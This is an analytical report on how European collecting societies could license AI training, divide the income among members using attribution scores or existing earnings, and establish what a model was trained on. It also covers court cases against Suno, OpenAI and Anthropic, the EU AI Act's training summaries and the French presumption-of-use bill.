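Informativeness is 1 if the score is a perfect guide to true contribution and 0 if it is useless. It was negative for 6 of the 22 catalogues (27%) with the EKFAC method and for 3 (14%) with D-TRAK, so in those catalogues a higher score tended to go with a lower true contribution. The two methods could rank creators similarly and still give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude.

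Zhang and colleagues also applied this to contracts. In their model, the best royalty rate is a creator's informativeness divided by their risk aversion, up to a maximum of 100%. For a creator with a risk aversion of 2, an informativeness of 0.9 gives a royalty of 45% of the revenue attributed to the catalogue, while 0.1 gives only 5%. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. At the accuracy they measured in audio, fixed fees were better for nearly all the creators. In a test with melodies and harmonies from 100 catalogues, the scores were also too imprecise for royalties.

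Han and colleagues found another problem. They tested four music models with six attribution methods and three variants, and split each score into three parts:

score = global influence + group influence + specific influence

The global part is a clip's average score over all 480 generated tracks. The group part is the clip's additional score for a cluster of similar tracks, and the specific part is what remains for one track. The global and group parts were substantial in every case. Earlier research found that a few clips rank near the top for almost any output, often because they are unusual or the model predicts them poorly.

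If a society paid by the raw scores, the owners of those few clips would collect part of nearly every payment, whatever users asked for. This wouldn't necessarily be an error. When Han and colleagues removed the highest-scoring clips at each level and retrained the models, the results indicated that those clips did affect the models. But the society itself would have to decide whether to pay for influence on the whole model or on particular songs.

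Tools that look for similar-sounding music don't solve the problem either. *Computational Copyright* (2023) found that similarity can identify the most influential samples but misses the broader contribution of the rest of the data.

### An illustration with two songwriters

Suppose a music generator has €100 million in net revenue in Germany and pays GEMA's published rate of 30%. Suppose GEMA then deducts 14.1% for administration, its overall cost rate in 2025:

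€100 million × 0.30 = €30 million

€30 million × (1 − 0.141) = €25.77 million

All the figures in this example are invented. A training dataset contains 10 million works, all represented by GEMA. One songwriter has had several hits, earns €200,000 a year through GEMA and has 200 works in the dataset. Another is little known, earns €200 a year and has 50 works in it.

GEMA had €1.149 billion to distribute for 2025, so sharing the licence money in proportion to existing earnings would add 2.24% to each member's income from GEMA. Sharing it equally would pay about €2.58 per work. To illustrate sharing by attribution, the table uses two invented sets of scores. In the concentrated set, the hit songwriter has 0.1% of all influence and the little-known songwriter has 0.0001%. In the flatter set, they have 0.01% and 0.001%.

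| Method | Hit songwriter | Little-known songwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Existing earnings | €4,484 | €4.48 |
| Equal share per work | €515 | €129 |
| Attribution, concentrated scores | €25,770 | €26 |
| Attribution, flatter scores | €2,577 | €258 |

The hit songwriter gets a thousand times as much as the little-known one under the first method, but only four times as much under the second. If the developer added three million more works to the dataset, the equal share would fall to €1.98 per work and the little-known songwriter would get €99.

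Both sets of attribution scores rank the hit songwriter higher, but that songwriter would earn ten times as much under one as under the other. *Computational Copyright* similarly found in economic simulations that the design of the attribution system greatly affected how concentrated the income was. Choosing the software would therefore be as much a decision about how to divide the money as a vote on the society's rules is.

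### What have societies decided?

VG WORT's *Verteilungsplan* (2026), which applies to payments from 2028, divides the society's income from internal AI use among five existing areas: fiction and children's books, newspapers and magazines, academic and other non-fiction books, academic and trade journals, and online publications. VG WORT uses its own surveys to determine each area's share, and its administrative board approves the result. The usual distribution rules apply within each area.

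In effect, VG WORT treats AI much like photocopying. An author can receive money even if no company has ever put their work into an AI tool, and a heavily used article doesn't automatically earn more. VG WORT has a separate rule for press articles that it helps to license through the company Presse Monitor. Journalists receive this money as a percentage added to their press review payments, if they wrote for a publication the AI licence covers.

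These rules don't cover the training of public models. GEMA's 30% licence does, but in its description of the licence GEMA doesn't explain how it would divide the money among members. Welp told ZEVEDI that less established songwriters would get a share, and that GEMA often cross-subsidises them from more popular works. The method of division matters because a share as small as the €4.48 in the illustration would do little to subsidise them.

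### Deductions, publishers and money from abroad

The society first deducts its costs. GEMA's average deduction of 14.1% might be too high for AI, since one large developer is cheaper to bill than thousands of cafés. GEMA's *Informationen zu den Sparten GOP und GOP VR* (2026) lists a 9% commission for social media, plus a deduction of 1% of part of the income for social and cultural purposes. A 9% deduction would leave €27.3 million in the illustration instead of €25.77 million. But GEMA's costs could rise if it had to check attribution scores for millions of tracks.

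Publishers take their share next. If GEMA applied its usual rule for performances, a publisher would get a third of the hit songwriter's €4,484, leaving the songwriter €2,989.

For text, VG WORT gives authors 70% of AI licence income for non-academic works but only 25% for academic ones, and publishers get the rest. Academic authors get a larger share of the levies on copying devices, at 66.7% for a book and 70% for a journal article. A likely reason is that the levies are statutory payments, while an AI licence needs exclusive rights that academic authors often sign over to publishers. If a work has no publisher, the author gets the full amount.

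Small sums may never reach the author. If an author's payments from VG WORT total less than €10 over three years, the society returns the money to the general pot. An author whose only VG WORT income was €3 a year from AI licences would get nothing.

Money from abroad can be just as hard to assign. GEMA received €90.4 million from foreign societies in 2025. AI income from abroad might be handled under rules like VG WORT's. If a foreign society sends data on particular works and uses, VG WORT normally pays those works' authors individually. If it sends only a lump sum, VG WORT adds the money to its domestic income for the same kind of use. A Swedish society's payment for the use of particular German books could therefore go to German authors in general. Both societies may also charge for handling the money. If each deducted 14.1%, authors and publishers would share 73.8% of the original fee.

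### Would the payments be large enough to matter?

GEMA had 103,094 members at the end of 2025. In the illustration, an equal payment to each of them would come to about €250, which might pay for a new microphone but not for the time to write an album. In practice, some of the money would go to foreign songwriters.

Even this assumes a very successful service. Zhang and colleagues cite annual recurring revenue of $300 million for Suno, so the hypothetical service would earn roughly a third as much in Germany alone as Suno earned worldwide.

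GEMA and SACEM expect far larger losses. According to Welp, their joint study from January 2024, based on about 10,000 responses from members, suggested that AI music could reduce income by 27% in 2028. For GEMA, 27% of the amount it distributed for 2025 would be about €310 million. To replace that at a rate of 30% and a cost of 14.1%, AI services would need German net revenue of:

€310 million ÷ 0.859 ÷ 0.30 ≈ €1.2 billion

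The forecast is uncertain, and the members who answered the survey had an interest in the result. Still, licence fees would have to be much larger than those in the illustration to offset even a moderate fall in royalties. For a text author, a modest AI payment could at least be similar in size to what the society pays now. One of VG WORT's flat library payments for fiction authors was €74 in September 2026, according to VG WORT's *Ausschüttung im September 2026 für 2025* (2026).

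### Is a rough method good enough?

Attribution scores can point the wrong way for a quarter of catalogues, which is an obvious objection to a society basing people's income on them. One reply, drawn from Welp's comparison with pubs, is that authors have long accepted payments that only roughly reflect how people use their work.

Radio airplay is a sensible guide to what pubs play, because both depend on what is popular. A songwriter's earnings are less likely to show how useful their music was for training. A model might learn much more from a little-known recording with an unusual instrument than from the fiftieth copy of a hit.

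Sharing licence money according to existing earnings is cheap and predictable, and members can understand the rule well enough to vote on it. They can't easily check an attribution score without access to the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting societies could audit the scores for them. An audit would be particularly useful for finding consistent errors. Random errors partly cancel out over millions of tracks, but a method that always undervalues the same songwriter will underpay that person every year.

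GEMA's experience with YouTube suggests a compromise. A society could distribute most AI income according to existing earnings or equally per work, and a small part according to attribution scores. The evidence from music models supports keeping that part small for now, but the society could increase it if the scores came closer to the results of retraining a model.

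## Can societies find out what a model was trained on?

A collecting society needs to know which works a developer copied, both to claim money and to share it out. The developer's records are the best source, but developers rarely publish them, so the society has to rely on tests of the finished model, court orders, the terms of the society's licences, or the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires.

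### Testing a model from outside

GEMA proved its cases in Munich by prompting the models, which works when a model reproduces a song recognisably. A failed prompt proves little, because a filter may have blocked the answer or the model may have learned from the song without memorising it. Developers also dispute the evidence from successful prompts. According to Complete Music Update, Suno maintained after losing that GEMA had needed "complex, iteratively refined prompts".

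Membership inference is a way to test whether a model was trained on a work that it doesn't reproduce. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from their training data. A tester calculates a score for a lyric from these probabilities, then compares it with the scores of lyrics that the developer can't have used.

A fair comparison between texts a model was trained on and texts it hasn't seen is hard to make. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, points out that many benchmarks use publication dates to decide which texts a model can't have seen. But a test that compares lyrics from 2015 with lyrics from 2026 may only detect changes in slang. A collecting society could make a better comparison than most outsiders, because its members could supply unreleased lyrics from the same years as the released ones.

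The study also warns that a weak result doesn't mean training left no trace, since the test may have measured the wrong thing. By contrast, *As If We've Met Before* (2025) presents a model's uncertainty about a text as a reliable sign of whether the model was trained on it. A court would want to know how often any such test wrongly flags works that weren't used in training before relying on it.

Suppose a test detects 60% of the lyrics a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A society checks 100,000 lyrics, of which the developer used 1,000:

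Correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.60 = 600

Wrongly flagged: 99,000 × 0.01 = 990

Most of the flagged lyrics would be false alarms. If the developer had used half of the lyrics, the same test would flag 30,000 correctly and 500 wrongly, so the test is much more convincing when the society already has good reason to suspect large-scale copying. It also requires the probabilities that chatbot companies rarely reveal.

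Rights holders can also hide invented passages, called copyright traps, in their texts before a model is trained. If the model later predicts such a passage unusually well, its developer probably trained it on those texts. A society could ask licensed lyrics websites to include traps, but these would not detect copying that took place before they were added. A trap may also have to be repeated many times to be detectable, and developers often remove duplicates from training data.

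### What a court can order

In the Suno case, the order to disclose use and revenue covers only three songs and one chorus. According to PPC Land, GEMA must provide €70,000 in security to enforce the disclosure and damages orders before they are final.

This information will help GEMA calculate damages for those four works. But the order doesn't require Suno to hand over its dataset or say which other GEMA songs were among its millions of recordings. GEMA got the order because it had already proved infringement, so for any other song it would have to find evidence of infringement first.

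In the United States, by contrast, plaintiffs don't have to prove infringement before they can seek evidence of it. Once a lawsuit gets past the early objections, discovery lets each side demand documents relevant to the claims before trial, and these may include training data. Discovery can cover far more works than testing the model with prompts. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covered about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, an arrangement that is possible only if someone can establish which books the developer took.

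Discovery is expensive, and courts often keep the documents confidential, so other rights holders may learn little from them. ASCAP and BMI would also struggle to use it, because they don't control training rights. A European society could instead apply to a US federal court under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which allows the court to order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The judge can refuse, and a developer would probably object that the request was too broad.

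### What a licensee has to report

Article 17 of the 2014 directive on collective management requires users to give a society the information they have that it needs to collect and distribute money. A licensed AI developer should therefore report which of the society's works are in its training data, just as a radio station reports its playlist.

The directive requires users to report only information "at their disposal", so a developer that never recorded the titles it trained on may have nothing to send. It also defines a user as someone who needs permission from rights holders or has to pay them, so a developer that denies needing a licence will also deny having to report.

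A contract could demand more, such as requiring the developer to record the source, download date and fingerprint of every training file and to let an independent auditor inspect the records. STIM already requires monthly reports that identify works, and GEMA knows what is in PLAI because it supplies the files.

But a customer that trains on PLAI could also train on recordings from elsewhere. To find them, an auditor would need access to everything the customer used, including material licensed from others under confidential contracts. One solution is a contract clause that lets the auditor see the whole dataset but report only the works that the society represents. Societies can negotiate this clause only with developers that want a licence, and those are probably not the developers they most need to inspect.

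### What the AI Act makes developers publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, whether or not they have a licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
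|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | Names of crawlers, dates, types of content and the top 10% of domain names |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or audio. The developer ranks domain names by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

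A developer with a GEMA licence would only have to say that it had licensed some audio, without naming GEMA. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about their own licences. That is true of GEMA, but its members and other societies may not know the details.

The template doesn't require a list of works. According to the Commission, such a list would go beyond a "summary", which under the Act's recitals should be comprehensive but not technically detailed. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. CSPLA (2024), a French government advisory body on copyright, had argued that the Act didn't rule out a list of protected content.

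Even a complete summary would therefore give a society only part of the evidence it needs. If a lyrics website appeared among the top domains, GEMA would know that the developer had used the site, but not which songs it had taken. A fan's blog would probably be too small to appear. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain missing from the list. A society could send thousands of addresses at once, but developers don't have to answer.

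The AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that rights holders still have to prove in court that a developer used their content.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models released before August 2025. These include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

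Companies that make music generators may not have to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a large model that can only generate music from prompts and lyrics. The Commission doesn't consider it a general-purpose model because its abilities are so narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, but they suggest that the disclosure rule doesn't cover the kind of company that music societies are most worried about.

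### What the published summaries contain

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five documents to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, a tracker based on their work, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including some from each of those six companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but didn't have one. Neither list included a dedicated music generator.

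The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. Some of the best grades went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss project Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a summary provides the required information, and a high grade doesn't prove that the developer disclosed everything.

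By August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of training data and evaluated 38 of them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. A society that knew the version could search it for lyrics websites.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has both of these gaps. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and more than a million hours of audio. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't give the version. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "region-specific portals". The template also has yes and no boxes for whether the developer has licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added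 a third box, "Other", and ticked that.

GEMA can learn from this summary that OpenAI used a great deal of audio and text, but not whether it used any particular song, or even which lyrics websites it crawled. The summary also provides little information about how one model differs from another. OpenAI described its private third-party data for GPT-5.5 in the same words, except for the model's name.

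### Should developers have to disprove use?

Lawmakers could instead shift the burden of proof. Under a French bill by the senator Laure Darcos, courts would presume that a developer used a protected work if some indication makes this plausible. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), the version a committee approved in June, allows the indication to come from the system's development, deployment or output. The developer could then try to prove otherwise. The rule would also apply to pending civil lawsuits.

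Under this bill, a society might need much less evidence than GEMA produced in Munich. A line of a lyric in a chatbot's answer or a lyrics website listed in a training summary could be enough. But the court would presume only that the developer used the work. The developer could still argue that the text and data mining exception allowed the copying, or that French law doesn't apply to training in California. The bill would therefore help most with works that have been validly opted out of the exception.

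The bill followed failed talks between rights holders and developers, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, but it is not yet law. Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that a National Assembly committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026).

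The French AI company Mistral and AFNUM, which represents the digital industry, oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The industry has warned that some models could leave France, although Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that the industry named none. The Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) argues that the bill would require impossible proof of a negative, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI.

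A developer can more easily prove that it didn't train on a work if it has kept its training data. Ten trillion tokens of English text, at about four characters each, take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Searching that text for a lyric would cost very little compared with training the model, though altered lyrics and cover versions are harder to find. For a small company, the legal fees might be a bigger burden than the search.

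Developers also say that revealing their data would expose trade secrets. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrets don't justify refusing all disclosure. In a lawsuit, a court could let an independent expert search the data without showing it to the society. This would protect the developer better than a public list of works.

The objection that the bill's threshold is too low is stronger. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one. If one is enough, a court might treat almost any openly accessible web page as plausibly used, since most large developers use Common Crawl. The committee rejected *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have exempted developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A developer could then have avoided the presumption by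 publishing a summary that named no individual works.

The European Parliament supports a similar idea for the whole EU. In a non-binding resolution in 2026, it called for itemised lists of the protected works used in training and for a rebuttable presumption of use when developers don't meet transparency requirements. Only the Commission can propose such a law. *IA et droit d'auteur* (Burnod, 2026) reported on 19 November that twelve EU governments were preparing a joint request on AI and copyright for the next day.

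### Getting a dataset taken down

When a dataset is public, rights holders can search it themselves and try to have it removed. Books3 contained the text of about 196,000 books, which its creator had taken from a pirate library. The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for publishers, collecting societies and other rights holders, found its members' books in the dataset. In 2023 the alliance got The Eye, a website that hosted Books3, to take the dataset down.

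By then, developers had had almost three years to download it. Anthropic did so in early 2021, according to the judgment in *Bartz*. Other copies stayed online after The Eye removed its own, and the takedown did not affect models that companies had already trained. The AI Accountability Lab found that developers' summaries rarely explain what happens when a public dataset they use is taken down.

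A takedown can make a dataset harder to find and warn later users that it is illegal. But it may encourage developers to keep their sources secret. The Rights Alliance could identify its members' books only because Books3 was open to inspection.

### One song or the whole dataset

A recognisable lyric in a model's output can prove that the developer used the song. To verify a whole dataset, a society has to establish that the developer has disclosed everything in it, and no single output can show that.

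Suppose a developer gives an auditor 10 million recordings. Software can match known recordings, but people may have to identify cover versions, so the auditor checks a random sample of 3,000 and finds no GEMA songs. A standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit at three divided by the sample size:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 recordings

The dataset could still contain up to 10,000 recordings of GEMA songs. A larger sample would lower this limit, but only for the files the developer has handed over. The developer might have kept pirated recordings on another server.

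The auditor could compare the size of the dataset with the training logs. If the logs show that the model processed 10 million different recordings and the developer provided only 6 million, at least 4 million are missing. A developer could also publish a fingerprint of the dataset before training, which would expose any later changes. Neither check would catch a developer that falsified its logs or left the same files out from the beginning. Retraining the model on the disclosed data and comparing the results would be a stronger test, but it could cost as much as the original training.

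A society can divide licence money without a verified record of the training data if it bases each member's share on existing earnings. But it needs that record to tell members who have opted out whether the developer excluded their songs from training.

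## Do societies achieve more than individual claimants and regulators?

Collecting societies have so far not achieved more than individual claimants and regulators. By December 2026, a class action had secured the largest known payment from an AI developer, and record companies had done the most to change what a music generator trains on. Collecting societies had sold a few small licences and won the clearest rulings, but those rulings covered only 14 songs.

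| | Who bears the cost | Standing | Reach | Remedy | Effect on training so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single author | The author | Own works | A few works | Injunction, damages | Hardly any |
| Class action | Lawyers, who recover it from a settlement | Owners of eligible works | All eligible works, unless the owner opts out | Money for past copying | Pirate libraries became riskier |
| Record or publishing company | The company | Rights it owns or controls | Its own catalogue | Damages, licences, changes to the product | Suno replaced its models |
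| European Commission | The public | Needs no copyright | Providers of general-purpose models | Orders, market restrictions, fines | First requests for information |
| Collecting society | All its members | Rights in its mandates | Its repertoire, if the mandates cover AI | Injunctions, disclosure, damages, licences | Two first-instance wins, small licensed models |

### One author against a developer

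An author who acts alone can refuse any licence, but also bears the whole risk of a lawsuit. Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a single photograph and has lost twice so far. GEMA must put up €1 million in security to enforce all its Munich injunctions before they are final, an amount few songwriters could afford. A songwriter also can't use section 131(2), the rule that let GEMA challenge Suno's American training in a German court.

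In the US, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringed. A novelist with one book could easily spend more than the award on lawyers. Even after opting out of the class settlement with Anthropic, about 100 authors and publishers acted together by filing a group of joined lawsuits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

### Half a million books without a society

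In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three authors represented the owners of 482,460 works that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a federal judge in California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, or 6.8% of the fund, as Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports. With expenses, a reserve for administration and $15,000 for each of the three authors, the deductions came to $122.5 million. Owners claimed money for 440,490 works, so each work should receive:

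($1,500,000,000 − $122,461,308) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,127

The deductions amount to 8.2%, against GEMA's average of 14.1%, though the lawyers had only one defendant to collect from.

The settlement also covered people who had never joined any organisation. The administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential class members and reached owners of 99.5% of the works. Owners claimed for 91.3% of the works, whereas the usual claim rate in class actions may be below 10%. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, counts 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the works. An extended collective licence similarly includes authors who stay silent, but it permits future use, whereas this settlement only closed old claims.

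But the settlement covered only a fraction of the millions of pirated books. Many authors were ineligible because their books' copyrights were not registered in the US. They keep their claims but would have to pursue them separately. German law requires no registration, so GEMA faced no such obstacle in Munich.

Authors also complained about sharing the money. By default, if the contract for a trade book is still in force, the author and publisher each get half, about $1,564. Under VG WORT's split for AI licences, the author of a non-academic book would get 70%, about $2,189. Bloomsbury expected around $21 million from its 14,087 titles. Three appeals followed in August. At least two were apparently about which law firms should share in the fees, and Writer Beware warned that the third might delay payments.

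### What *Bartz* left free

The settlement made pirate libraries a very expensive source of books. It requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from two of them and any copies, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. But the company stated that it had trained none of its commercially released language models on either collection. If so, the settlement did not force Anthropic to change any model its customers used.

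It also left developers a cheap alternative to licensing. Judge Alsup had held in *Bartz* in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. If a second-hand copy costs $10, one copy of each of the 482,460 works would cost about $4.8 million before scanning. Developers may therefore buy books instead of licences from a collecting society.

The authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over chatbot output and anything Anthropic did later. Anthropic bought no licence for the future, so the authors will get no further income from the company unless they win another case or negotiate a deal. Sony and Warner have since sued Anthropic over songs. In their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), they dismiss the $1.5 billion settlement as "just the cost of doing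 business".

*Bartz* did affect music. In September 2025, the month of the Anthropic settlement, the major record companies accused Suno of ripping recordings from YouTube. Music Business Worldwide saw a direct connection, because *Bartz* had shown how much using an unlawful source could cost a developer.

### How the record companies obtained their deals

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner made deals with both Suno and Udio that November. Sony has not settled with either. It filed a second lawsuit against Udio in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

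American procedure gave the companies something GEMA never got, a look at the training data. They had first named 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. After gaining access to the data, Universal and Sony filed a second suit on 18 September 2026 that lists 60,202 more, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains. At the maximum of $150,000 for each recording, the two lawsuits could in theory cost Suno:

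560 × $150,000 = $84 million

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.03 billion

Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, so the second figure exceeds the company's value. A court would be unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, and a finding of fair use would remove most of the threat. Suno has asked the judge to pause the new case until the court decides the fair use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

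Record companies can also use a licence to change the product. Udio persuaded Universal to license it by agreeing to replace its general music generator with a service for remixing songs by artists who take part. Users can't download the results. Suno wants to offer remixes alongside its generator. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) gives this as the likely reason Universal is still suing it. Universal can refuse a licence until it gets the product it prefers, but GEMA has less room to do so because it has a duty to license.

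### Did Suno train its new model only on licensed music?

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026, as its announcement, *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), confirms. *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives the date as 9 November, but that article appeared on 10 September.

The accounts of the training data differ too. Schwarzkopp understood from Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, that v6 used only licensed data, so far all from Warner. Shulman doesn't make that claim in his written announcement. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said that Suno had trained the model from scratch on a mixture of licensed and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony.

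Suno says "user data" here means users' preferences, not audio they uploaded. Its service records which of the two versions of a song the user likes better. Brody also told Axios that v6 drew on what Suno had learned from earlier models about the technology and users' preferences (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

Universal and Sony object to this kind of inheritance. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in their September lawsuit they accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, which Suno denies. The argument might be that the older models learned from recordings Suno had ripped from YouTube, users chose between the songs those models produced, and Suno used the choices to improve v6. The choices contain no recordings, but they might not exist without them.

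Learning which chorus users prefer is much less like copying than storing a song is, so the companies may find this claim hard to win. They would have a stronger case if Suno had trained v6 on the songs its older models generated. Suno's users have agreed to terms that would allow this, but Suno says it used only their preferences.

### Was it the labels or the societies?

Warner is the most likely to have brought about Suno's move to licensed models. When Warner and Suno settled on 25 November 2025, they announced that licensed models would replace Suno's existing ones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). GEMA won its case against Suno in Munich eight months later, so that judgment can't explain the original promise, although it may have made Suno keener to keep it.

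GEMA's lawsuit might still have contributed to Suno's deal with Warner. It had been pending since January 2025, and the Munich court hearing it ruled against OpenAI two weeks before the deal. But the American lawsuit threatened Suno's main market and exposed it to much larger damages, and Warner could offer recordings as part of a settlement. No public evidence shows that GEMA's case influenced the terms.

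The collecting society GEMA obtained rulings that a memorised song in a model is a copy, and other rights holders can cite those rulings. Settlements could not achieve this because they leave the legal question open. Warner's deal with Suno gives nothing to songwriters outside Warner's catalogue, and much of it is secret. Universal and Sony asked for documents about Suno's plans after the deal, but a judge refused their request, according to Music Business Worldwide.

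The deals also don't settle how much musicians get. Suno shares part of its revenue with the companies and leaves them to distribute it. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that Warner and BMG have promised to pay artists and songwriters but have not said how much. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over AI settlement money, as Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported. GEMA hasn't explained how it would divide AI income either, but its members can read and vote on the rules.

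Warner's licence may not be enough for v6. The band Alphaville recorded "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", two of the songs in GEMA's lawsuit, for a Warner label. If Warner gave Suno those recordings, Suno would still need the songwriters' permission, unless an exception or fair use applied. Suno has not announced a licence from GEMA, Koda or SOCAN.

### What the Commission has done since August

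Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. It doesn't have to own any rights, find a willing author or prove that a model memorised a song. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

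These powers could help with disclosure more than with payment. The Commission can fine a developer for an inadequate copyright policy or a missing summary of training data. But it doesn't decide whether the developer infringed a particular author's copyright, and authors get no share of the fine. Its guidelines suggest that a generator that only makes music, such as Suno, falls outside these duties.

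The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office was very cooperative before August but now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or complied by other means. No fine or decision over copyright appears to have followed by early December.

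Cases could take years. Under a draft procedure, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would help the Commission pursue a slow case, but a musician may have lost a good deal of work by the time it ends.

The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool. A collecting society could use it well, because it can gather evidence from thousands of members and employ someone to write the complaint. An author who finds that a summary names no websites could also complain, but would probably have little idea which works were affected.

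Competition authorities have gone further than the AI Office. In March 2024 the French authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about its negotiations with news publishers. Among other breaches, Google had used their content for its chatbot Bard without telling them. The publishers received none of the fine, but the commitments obliged Google to negotiate with them in good faith.

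### Do publishers bargain from strength?

Advocate General Szpunar thinks the law can let publishers protect their own interests. In his opinion on Google's chatbot, he would let them block crawlers by technical means and sue when an answer reproduces an article too closely. According to Schrepel, Szpunar concludes that this puts publishers in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news.

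Schrepel, a competition scholar, asks what each side would do if they failed to agree. Szpunar himself observes that Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may suffer in the search results. Schrepel thinks this undermines Szpunar's conclusion, because the publisher could lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google could use another newspaper for its chatbot.

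An Advocate General's opinion from July 2025, in a case about Meta and payments to the press, is closer to Schrepel's view. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises it as describing "a strong imbalance between platforms and publishers".

The strength of Schrepel's argument depends on the product, though. Google-Extended lets a website refuse training for Gemini without leaving the search results, but it doesn't keep articles out of Google's AI search summaries. Publishers can therefore refuse training more freely than they can refuse those summaries. They also have less to fear from blocking a developer that sends them few readers. But the second half of Schrepel's argument still applies to training, since no single newspaper is essential to a language model.

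The same may be true of music. Suno trained its new model, v6, without recordings from Universal or Sony, yet calls it its best so far. Brody says that many of the improvements had nothing to do with the data. He has an obvious reason to say this while Suno is in a dispute with both companies, but if he is right, a developer can do without even a very large catalogue.

### How far does pooling change the balance?

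When rights holders pool their works in a society, a developer that is refused a licence has fewer substitutes. Suppose a chatbot's answers about one country's news earn its developer €10 million a year with ten newspapers and €9.8 million with any nine of them. The developer would lose €200,000 a year without any one newspaper, so it will pay each no more than that, and ten newspapers negotiating separately can get at most €2 million between them. A society that could withhold all ten might ask for up to €10 million.

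That figure is lower if the developer has other sources. If it could still earn €7 million using material from a public broadcaster and the foreign press, it would pay the society no more than €3 million. If some members sold their articles directly, the society would have even less to withhold.

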